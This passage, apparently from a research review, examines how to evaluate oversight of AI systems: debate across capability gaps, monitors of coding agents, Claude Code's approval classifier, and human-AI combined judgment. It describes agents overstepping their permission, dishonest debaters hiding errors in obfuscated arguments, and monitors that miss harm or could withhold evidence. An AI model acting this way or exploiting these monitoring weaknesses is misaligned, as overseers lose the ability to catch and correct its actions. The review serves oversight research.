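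A dishonest debater might also use an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that even an equally capable opponent can't locate. The honest debater would then know that the conclusion was false but have nothing specific to show the judge. Experiments on questions with short, quotable evidence are unlikely to reveal this problem.

The AI debaters had also mostly been trained to be honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed some models to mislead, and training overrode that instruction in the model solving the problems, but they describe this as a relatively mild test.

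Probably the most important evidence against extrapolating is that results tend to get worse as the gap grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer, an advantage that in chess means winning about ten games in eleven. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games, and the rates fell further for stronger systems. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the performance gap recovered on an image task fell steadily as the supervisor dropped further behind.

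Using each generation to check the next keeps every gap small but creates more chances to fail. If each handover has a 95% chance of working and the failures are independent, there is about a 60% chance that all ten handovers in a series of ten work. The failures may well not be independent, since a flaw that one generation misses could carry over to all the later ones.

These experiments are therefore better at ruling methods out than at showing that they work. A method that can't help a judge who is slightly behind probably won't help one who is far behind, but success across a small gap is only weak evidence that a method will work across a large one. Evaluators would learn more by testing several gap sizes and reporting how fast performance falls as the gap grows.

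### Replacing the expert ceiling

Automated checks, as well as experts, can provide an upper reference. A program can check each step of a proof that no person could find, and tests can run code that no reviewer understands. On such tasks, evaluators can keep measuring oversight methods after AI has surpassed every expert, as long as they hide the results of the check from the judge.

The bug-fixing study, for example, used mathematical proof to decide whether each repair met a stated specification. People still have to judge whether the specification is complete, as with any formal check, but that is usually easier than checking the program itself. Elasky and colleagues noticed mismatches between the tests and the task descriptions while running debates on one coding benchmark, so a critic can sometimes help correct the answer key.

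Evaluators can also build an answer key by planting faults, including bugs that no checker could have found. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle bugs that resemble real AI mistakes, because the bugs people insert are quite different.

Another approach is to break the work into steps that a person can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as the verifier of a single model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If a false claim has a 25% chance of passing each check and the checks fail independently, it has about a 1.6% chance of passing three. If the person misunderstands the claim in the same way each time, the chance may stay close to 25%. Researchers can measure both error rates on claims with known answers, so human performance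 on each step, though not on the whole judgment, is again a meaningful baseline.

None of this works well for research strategies or policy recommendations, which no program can check and which may take years to prove right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that their results carry over to such work, as do Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. Plausible but unsound arguments may be harder to spot there than in mathematics. Researchers could at least practise transferring a method by developing it on one checkable subject, applying it unchanged to a very different one, and looking at the answer key only after the judges have given their final verdicts.

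## What should monitors of AI agents be compared with?

Many of the mistakes AI agents make are easy to recognise once someone points them out. Any experienced programmer knows why an agent shouldn't delete a live database. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and an agent, which plans its own work and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, may take hundreds of actions in one run. People can approve actions before they happen or read the record afterwards, but doing either carefully takes more time than most people will spend.

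For long runs, it is also important to state whether an error rate is per action or per run. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in a run of 200 harmless actions is $1 - 0.996^{200}$, or about 55%. Comparing the monitor's rate per action with a human reviewer's rate per run would not show which makes fewer errors.

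### Accuracy and coverage

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. Careful reviewers catch 90% of the harmful runs they read, but they have time to read only a random 1% of the runs. Those 1,000 runs contain one harmful run on average, so the reviewers find about one. A monitor that catches only 60% of harmful runs but checks every run finds 60. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless runs.

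A checker that reads a share $c$ of the runs and has a true positive rate $T$ finds a share $cT$ of the harmful ones. The reviewers find $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.9\%$ of the harmful runs, and the monitor finds 60%. The reviewers would have to read two-thirds of all runs to match the monitor.

Reviewers would score 30 points higher than the monitor if both read the same test items, but a company deciding whether to install the monitor should compare it with the 0.9% that the company's reviewers achieve now by reading 1,000 runs picked at random. Beating such a low figure is very weak evidence that the monitor is good, since a program that picked 1,000 runs at random for the reviewers would match it.

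The false alarms are manageable in this example. Reading all 1,059 flagged runs would take the reviewers only slightly longer than reading 1,000 random ones, and they would confirm about 54 harmful runs if they still caught 90% of the harmful runs they read. They should keep reading a few random runs as well, because otherwise nobody would discover a kind of harm that the monitor never flags.

### When the careful reader is the right standard

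The monitor's advantage disappears where people read everything. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 runs change a live payment system, 20 of those are harmful, and an engineer reads all 200. At the same accuracy as before, the engineer catches 18 and the monitor catches 12. Replacing the engineer would let through six more harmful changes, each potentially very expensive. For rare, high-stakes actions, the monitor should have to match a careful expert.

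Careful human reading is also the right baseline for an AI tool that decides what to do about flagged runs. Once a monitor has narrowed 100,000 runs to about 1,000, people have time to read those carefully, so the tool would be replacing careful human review. It should be tested on flagged runs, because the harmless ones among them looked suspicious enough to be flagged and are probably harder to clear than the average harmless run.

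### How people oversee agents in practice

Careful reading is rare in practice, at least while an agent is working. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent run, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

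The researchers suspect that people could skip watching their agents because the tasks they assigned were small and finished quickly. That explanation is less likely to apply to agents that run for hours, although longer runs are also harder to watch.

Developers focused most on reviewing the result, but their effort varied with the stakes. Those working on large existing systems sometimes checked an agent's code more strictly than a colleague's, while those building prototypes let the agent work freely. Review was tiring because they hadn't written the code and because each correction could change other parts of the program, so they had to read it all again. Some took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight.

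The 17 people described their own practices in the summer of 2025, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers chose experienced, heavy users, so typical users are probably less thorough. Still, a company that compared its monitor with a person watching every step would be comparing it with oversight that rarely happens.

People also miss errors when they do check an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. Of 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result, though this isn't a human miss rate because it partly reflects the agent's ability. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a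 shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

In the third study, the researchers tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason not to judge an oversight tool by its users' speed or confidence.

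A monitor that read the same log would probably have made the same mistake about the shopping cart, so a person and a monitor may make the same errors if both rely on the agent's account of its work. Claude Code's auto mode avoids part of this problem because its classifier never receives the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions. The classifier doesn't receive command output either, which protects it from hostile text but prevents it from checking whether the commands worked.

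### From permission prompts to a classifier

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March account, and 97% according to its August article. Many had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or set the program to stop prompting them about shell commands.

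If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence, because the researchers planted the dangerous commands. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They stopped about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

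Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to reconstruct the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Hurried approvers are a weak baseline, and they also make poor second checkers. Adding these testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they rejected only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

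The experiment may exaggerate how badly people do at work, since the testers had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so their false positive rate can't be compared with the classifier's. But the classifier blocked very few ordinary actions in the March test, so a difference in false positives is unlikely to explain a 75-point gap.

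The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. For one of the four tests below, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions.

| Test | Classifier missed | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped (March) | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (March) | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers (August) | 11% | 86.4% |
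| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements (August) | 7% | Not measured |

The 52 real actions are the most realistic items, but they are so few that nine misses are compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also can't provide a fair human baseline, because it includes only actions that people had already caught, either because an employee refused them or because someone flagged them later.

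In August, Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a sensible standard for a default setting, which mostly affects people who never change it. But the comparison with average users provides no new evidence about careful users, so the March warning that careful users might lose some safety still applies.

The August article also compared real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, much as PRAIM's radiologists chose their viewer, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also leave out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share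 of serious ones would fall even if auto mode were no safer.

### What outsiders can conclude about a developer's monitoring

OpenAI compared a monitor of the agents its own staff use with what employees reported. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months and flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. The comparison is relevant because staff reports were already in use. But employees can report only problems they notice, so the comparison can't reveal those that both they and the monitor missed.

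The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, and many came from deliberate tests. A false positive rate of 1% would have produced 100,000 false alarms even on ten million runs. OpenAI's threshold for these alerts must therefore be much stricter than the one in the coverage example. This makes the alerts easy to review, but the monitor may also miss more.

Outside evaluators have more trouble judging such systems because the developer controls most of the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) is unlikely, partly because safeguards would probably limit the harm. An appendix describes the company's monitoring, which includes automated checks of past activity, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block actions.

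METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

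Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but redacted nothing. They could test the report's reasoning and see examples that the public couldn't. But to measure the monitor's miss rate themselves, they would have needed access to the system, so that they could plant harmful runs and count how many the monitor missed.

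They also asked a different question from the one Anthropic asked about auto mode. They were judging whether the remaining risk was low. That is a fixed standard, and a monitor could find far more than employees do and still fall short of it. Their main reason for accepting that the risk was low will also weaken as models become more capable, however well the monitoring compares with people.

### Responsibility and context

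Some developers have good reasons to approve an agent's work themselves, even if a monitor would catch more dangerous commands. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," one told Dhanorkar and colleagues. This developer's code was part of a larger system, and coworkers made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. If a monitor had cleared the code instead, the developer would have been unable to answer their questions.

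Users also know what they asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to clean up a set of code changes, for example, isn't permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A user who read the command would probably have seen this immediately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to remain important as models improve, because they found that people's idea of a correct result could change while the agent worked.

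None of this helps if the person doesn't read the request. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual long lists of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability", because they don't support effective checking. Someone who approves a dangerous command out of habit may get the blame without having made a real decision. Routine approval is therefore a weak baseline for catching dangerous actions, even though the user remains the best authority on what they wanted.

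It makes sense to ask users for that knowledge when they are likely to pay attention. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied put real effort into planning because it saved them work later. But approving a plan doesn't protect anyone if the agent departs from it. A monitor could compare each action with the plan and prompt the user when permission is unclear.

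To measure how much context a monitor loses, an evaluator can show users a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed and ask whether they had wanted them. The sample should include extra actions that are hard to undo, because these will be rare and a mistaken guess about permission does the most harm in those cases.

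## Do people and AI together judge better than the better of the two?

People working with AI usually outperform people working alone, but on average they do worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of the better of the two. If only measured performance had mattered, using the better one alone would on average have been the right choice.

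Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
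|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the bird result, which simply averaging the two sides couldn't produce. If the hypothesis is right, a combination that helps today may start to do harm once the tool becomes more accurate than its users.

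The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two on tasks where people chose between fixed options, and 0.19 better on tasks where they created something, although the gain was estimated from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. Most oversight is a choice between fixed options, since a checker either flags an item or doesn't.

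Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, the combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Still, the two analyses show the same pattern despite sharing almost no studies.

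Findings in particular fields are mostly similar. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier studies of face matching, and people with AI help were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI help didn't differ significantly from the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

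The best counterevidence comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two AI models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Chatting with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and chatting with Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16 points even though that model scored only 39%. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. Simply copying the AI's answers can't explain that improvement, though some of it may occur because a conversation gives the model several attempts.

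Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received one-way advice with explanations. On every item the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Overall, people with advice achieved only 21–38% of the gain an ideal chooser would have made. Most oversight tools give one-way advice, so this experiment is probably the better guide to them.

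### Assistance and routing

There are two main ways to use both judgments. In assistance, the person sees the AI's answer, evidence or critique and then decides. More than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 meta-analysis worked roughly like this. Routing keeps the two judgments separate and usually chooses between them by confidence, as in the mammography system that left only the uncertain scans to radiologists. (The deepfake ensembles averaged the two judgments instead.)

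The main danger of assistance is automation bias, which can lead a person to replace a right answer with the AI's wrong one. Routing avoids this as long as people don't see the AI's answer, but it requires a way to decide which answer to use.

The methods can also be combined by having a router send people the items on which the AI is unsure and giving them AI help to judge those items. But the AI performs worst on these items, so its help could easily mislead them.

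### Checking facts in AI output

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both methods on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI tool searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The tool was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of crowd workers.

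Routing helped. The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the tool's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the tool was right 60.5% of the time and the people's vote 71.3%, so the gain over the whole set was

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

This brought accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people judged only 15% of the sentences. The gain may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same data, although a range of other thresholds worked as well.

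They then tried nine kinds of assistance on the uncertain sentences, with a separate group of raters for each. The table shows individual raters' accuracy for two of them and for a group without help, depending on whether the tool's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
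| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

Showing raters the tool's verdict and reasoning helped most when the tool was right but hurt when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. Showing only the evidence helped when the tool was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A page that the tool misread can still contain the correct answer, and a rater who reads the quotation may notice it. Raters who were shown the tool's arguments for both verdicts, as in a debate, did about as well as those without help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as anything the other groups had to read.

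In a further round, the vote of raters who saw only the evidence was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. The evidence probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because that round was open to people who had taken part before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have improved their scores.

### From facts to deception

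Fact-checking suited this approach because the tool's confidence was informative and the evidence was easy to quote. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried it on 1,886 items from nine sources, including long documents, expert knowledge and the detection of deception. They set aside one source on which the AI, GPT-5-mini, was nearly perfect. On the 952 test items from the other eight sources, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time.

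The best router scored 69.3%, about four more right answers out of 952, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. The router found few of those because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

On items where the AI was least confident, people who saw its two most likely answers were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone and 28.4% for people without help. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. So people gained mainly by adopting correct answers that the AI had already given.

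Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and leave the uncertain parts to people. This helped with fact-finding and reading comprehension but failed on deception, probably because the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation and not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

### The largest test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues built on both studies with 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them closer to real oversight work. Raters decided, for example, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, whether an agent was sabotaging its task, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction as unsafe. Other items tested factual and cultural knowledge, reasoning, bias, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgments. Three raters judged each item in each condition,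 and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The four outcomes were:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

An ideal chooser would therefore reach 78.0%, nearly 13 points above Sonnet. A second model would have been less useful. On the test items, errors correlated more strongly between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (phi = 0.60) than between people and models (phi = 0.41). An ideal chooser would have scored 74.9% with the two models and 78.1–79.1% with people and one model. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

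On one set of household tasks, people were also better at refusing unsafe tasks, and Sonnet was better at accepting safe ones. People correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, while people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. People were more cautious, which helps if a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary refusal.

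Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, without marking a preferred answer. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it could answer with high confidence and left the rest to the rater.

| Assistance | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
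| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at that would have missed that people with assistance corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. Without help, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. With Sonnet's help, this fell to about 7% ($0.347 \times 0.206$), so even choosing the correct answer whenever the person or Sonnet had it would have given only about 72% accuracy.

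Routing did little better. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Some routers achieved small gains. Across all test items, the best router for Sonnet and unaided people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone, but an ideal router would have scored 79.1%.

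### How far the results reach

The raters were crowd workers, not professional moderators or security engineers. Experts would presumably correct more errors and might be harder to mislead, but the radiologists who saw AI predictions did no better on average than those who didn't.

The comparison between assisted and unaided people is also weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate online studies and have no record of random assignment, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from differences between the groups. For example, only 11 people supplied all the unaided answers about household robots. But with both kinds of assistance, accuracy was lower on the items the models got wrong and higher on the items they got right, which wouldn't happen if the assisted raters were just weaker in general.

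The assistants couldn't search the web, while the models they are compared with could on two of the datasets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's help. Some of that fall may have come from advice that was worse than the model's measured answers, so the exact size of the overall drop is uncertain.

Finally, the researchers chose tasks that were hard for AI, on which a model scored below 70% in screening. They rejected several monitoring benchmarks because models already scored around 95%. This was sensible for studying how to combine judgments, but it means the possible 13-point gain doesn't apply to oversight in general. If a tool is right 96% of the time, a perfect partner could add only four points.

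### Why the potential gains go unrealised

A router has to estimate both whether the AI is likely to be wrong and whether the person is likely to be right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong, and wrong on about 24% of those it got right. At those rates, if a router sends people 100 items and Sonnet is wrong on half of them, people would correct about 18 mistakes and introduce about 12, for a net gain of six. If Sonnet is wrong on a third of them, people would correct about 12 and introduce about 16. The router would break even if Sonnet were wrong on about 39% of the items sent to people, compared with its error rate of 35% across all items.

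Finding a batch with more than 39% errors should be easy, because Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the example assumes that people do as well on the selected items as on the rest, and items that confuse a model may confuse people too. Inconsistent answers from Sonnet were a good reason to ask a person about cultural knowledge but a bad reason to ask one about reasoning problems. When Sonnet was inconsistent, people were right in 33 of the 50 cultural knowledge disagreements in which one side was right, but in only 11 of 28 on reasoning problems.

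People's confidence was even less informative. Agreement among the three raters had an AUC of 0.64. Adjusting confidence scores to match actual accuracy doesn't solve this, because it can lower an overconfident 90% to a realistic 70% without making right answers easier to tell from wrong ones.

The hardest mistakes to catch are those the tool makes confidently. In the fact-checking study, the tool made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them on sentences that the router never sent to people. Sending people all the sentences the router held back wouldn't have helped, since the tool was right on about 92% of them and people on about 82%. The problem was worse in Shi and colleagues' study, on the three datasets about unsafe or deceptive behaviour. One router used the consistency of answers and another used the content of the question, but both missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that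 people could have made.

Assistance doesn't need to predict whether the person or the model is right, but it makes people's errors more like the model's. In one example, a user asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to guess which of two replies the user preferred. The replies made the same four points, but the first ended with a question about a film, while the second had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user preferred the first, and all three unaided raters chose it. Sonnet's note listed the second reply's fuller introduction as a strength and described the film question as out of place. All three raters who read the note chose the second reply.

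Hiding Sonnet's ranking didn't prevent this. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another option on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on the one about preferred replies, which is worse than picking at random. Sonnet wrote the reasons for every option and may have argued best for the one it ranked first.

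Automation bias can be rational for the rater. A rater who copied Sonnet on every item would have scored 65.3% instead of 62.5%, with much less effort. But that rater would have corrected none of Sonnet's mistakes, so paying raters for accuracy alone may encourage them to stop checking. Assistance may also make routing less accurate. Raters who had Gemini's help were more confident, so the router chose their answers more often. The result was 0.5 points less accurate than routing with unaided raters, although that difference could be chance.

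### Can better design close the gap?

There are good reasons to think that people and AI together judge better than the better of the two. In the fact-checking study, routing alone beat both people and the AI, and showing raters the evidence seems to have added a further gain. Most other experiments have tested few of the ways people and AI could work together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session and could not find out when the AI was wrong.

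People and AI together did better than the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations when people had both explanations and feedback, though the true figure could be zero. They did 0.31 standard deviations worse when people had explanations but no feedback. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Feedback is also scarce in real oversight, because reviewers may never learn whether an item they cleared was harmful. An organisation could provide some by planting cases with known answers and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

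Having people record a judgment before they see any advice is also promising. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues propose it for safety tasks but haven't tested it. Even if people still give in to bad advice, their first answer remains on record. The organisation can then send the item to someone else whenever that answer disagrees with the AI's, and can measure how often advice changes a right answer to a wrong one.

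However, judging first takes time, and it doesn't show anyone whose answer to trust when the person and the AI disagree. It may also make people cling to their first answer when the AI is right. The radiologists who saw AI predictions already gave those predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions.

Showing people evidence without a verdict has better experimental support, at least for checking facts. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be to show the command it ran and the file it changed, without the monitor's conclusion. But a monitor that misinterprets what happened may pick the wrong evidence, and a dishonest one could leave out whatever would expose the problem. In the fact-checking study, the tool quoted web pages word for word, so it couldn't invent quotations, but it could still choose them badly.

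Dividing work between people and AI is harder than it sounds. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was a correlation across studies. Shi and colleagues tried dividing the work on questions about cultural knowledge, where people were supposed to supply what the AI didn't know. Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

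A design that helps at first may stop helping as raters gain practice. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment once the raters had more practice, and individual raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing was still more accurate than either people or the AI alone, at 90.3%. But showing raters evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the tool's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help.

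## How should a combined system be evaluated?

Because the results of combining people and AI vary so much, an organisation has to test the arrangement it actually plans to use. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Name the decision that the test will inform, such as whether to show reviewers a tool's flags or to let the tool clear some items alone.
2. Test the current process, the person alone, the tool alone and the combination on the same items.
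3. Before anyone sees the results, fix the main measure and the margin by which the new arrangement has to win or may lose.
4. Report misses, false alarms, reviewing time and cost, with the uncertainty in each.
5. Break the results down by type of case.

The current process needs its own test because it often involves more than one person. It may be two readers and an arbitrator, or a team that has time to read only 1% of the items.

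Testing both processes on the same items makes differences much easier to detect. Suppose the current process catches 320 of 400 bad items and the combination catches 332, a gain of three percentage points. If they were tested on different sets of 400, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2.4 to +8.4 points. If they were tested on the same set, and the combination caught 20 items that the current process missed but missed 8 that the current process caught, the interval would narrow to between 0.4 and 5.6 points. Reviewers can't judge an item afresh after seeing the tool's output, so the evaluator should randomly assign different reviewers to each condition or leave several weeks between sessions.

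Evaluators should choose the main measure beforehand so that they can't pick whichever one looks best afterward. Comparing misses, false alarms, time and cost across five types of case takes 20 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and the new arrangement changed nothing, there is still a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. Results broken down this way are therefore better for finding problems to investigate than for declaring success.

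The right margin depends on the combined system's purpose. If it is meant to save time, a non-inferiority margin is enough. If it is meant to catch more, it should beat whichever of the person or the tool does better alone. The main measure may also need to give some misses more weight, since Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

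### Three ways to combine two verdicts

A system can flag an item if either checker flags it, or only if both do. If the person's and the tool's mistakes are independent, their true positive rates $T$ and false positive rates $F$ combine as follows:

$$T_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-T_{\text{tool}})(1-T_{\text{person}}) \qquad F_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-F_{\text{tool}})(1-F_{\text{person}})$$

$$T_{\text{both}} = T_{\text{tool}}\,T_{\text{person}} \qquad F_{\text{both}} = F_{\text{tool}}\,F_{\text{person}}$$

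In a third arrangement, the tool checks everything and a person decides only about the items it flags. The person reads fewer items than under "both", but the formulas are the same, because an item that the tool passes can't end up flagged under either rule.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are bad. The tool catches 90% of the bad items and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, while the person catches 80% and wrongly flags 2%.

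| Arrangement | Bad items caught | Good items flagged | Items the person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Tool alone | 90 | 495 | 0 |
| Flag if either flags | 98 | 683 | 10,000 |
| Flag only if both flag | 72 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Tool first, person decides | 72 | 10 | 585 |

The "either" rule suits tasks where a miss would do serious harm, and the other two suit tasks where a false alarm would. An evaluator should also check whether changing the tool's threshold would work as well as combining it with a person. The "either" rule has a false positive rate of 6.9%. If the tool alone could catch 97% at that rate, having a person read 10,000 items would add only one catch.

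The last row of the table is the least certain, because people may behave differently when they see only flagged items. About 15% of those items are bad, compared with 1% of the whole set, and the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed fewer cancers when cancers were common. If the person caught 90% of the flagged bad items and wrongly confirmed 10% of the flagged good ones, the combined system would catch 81 bad items and flag 50 good ones.

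Correlation changes the results too. The chance that both checkers flag a bad item becomes

$$T_{\text{tool}}T_{\text{person}} + \phi\sqrt{T_{\text{tool}}(1-T_{\text{tool}})\,T_{\text{person}}(1-T_{\text{person}})} = 0.72 + 0.12\,\phi$$

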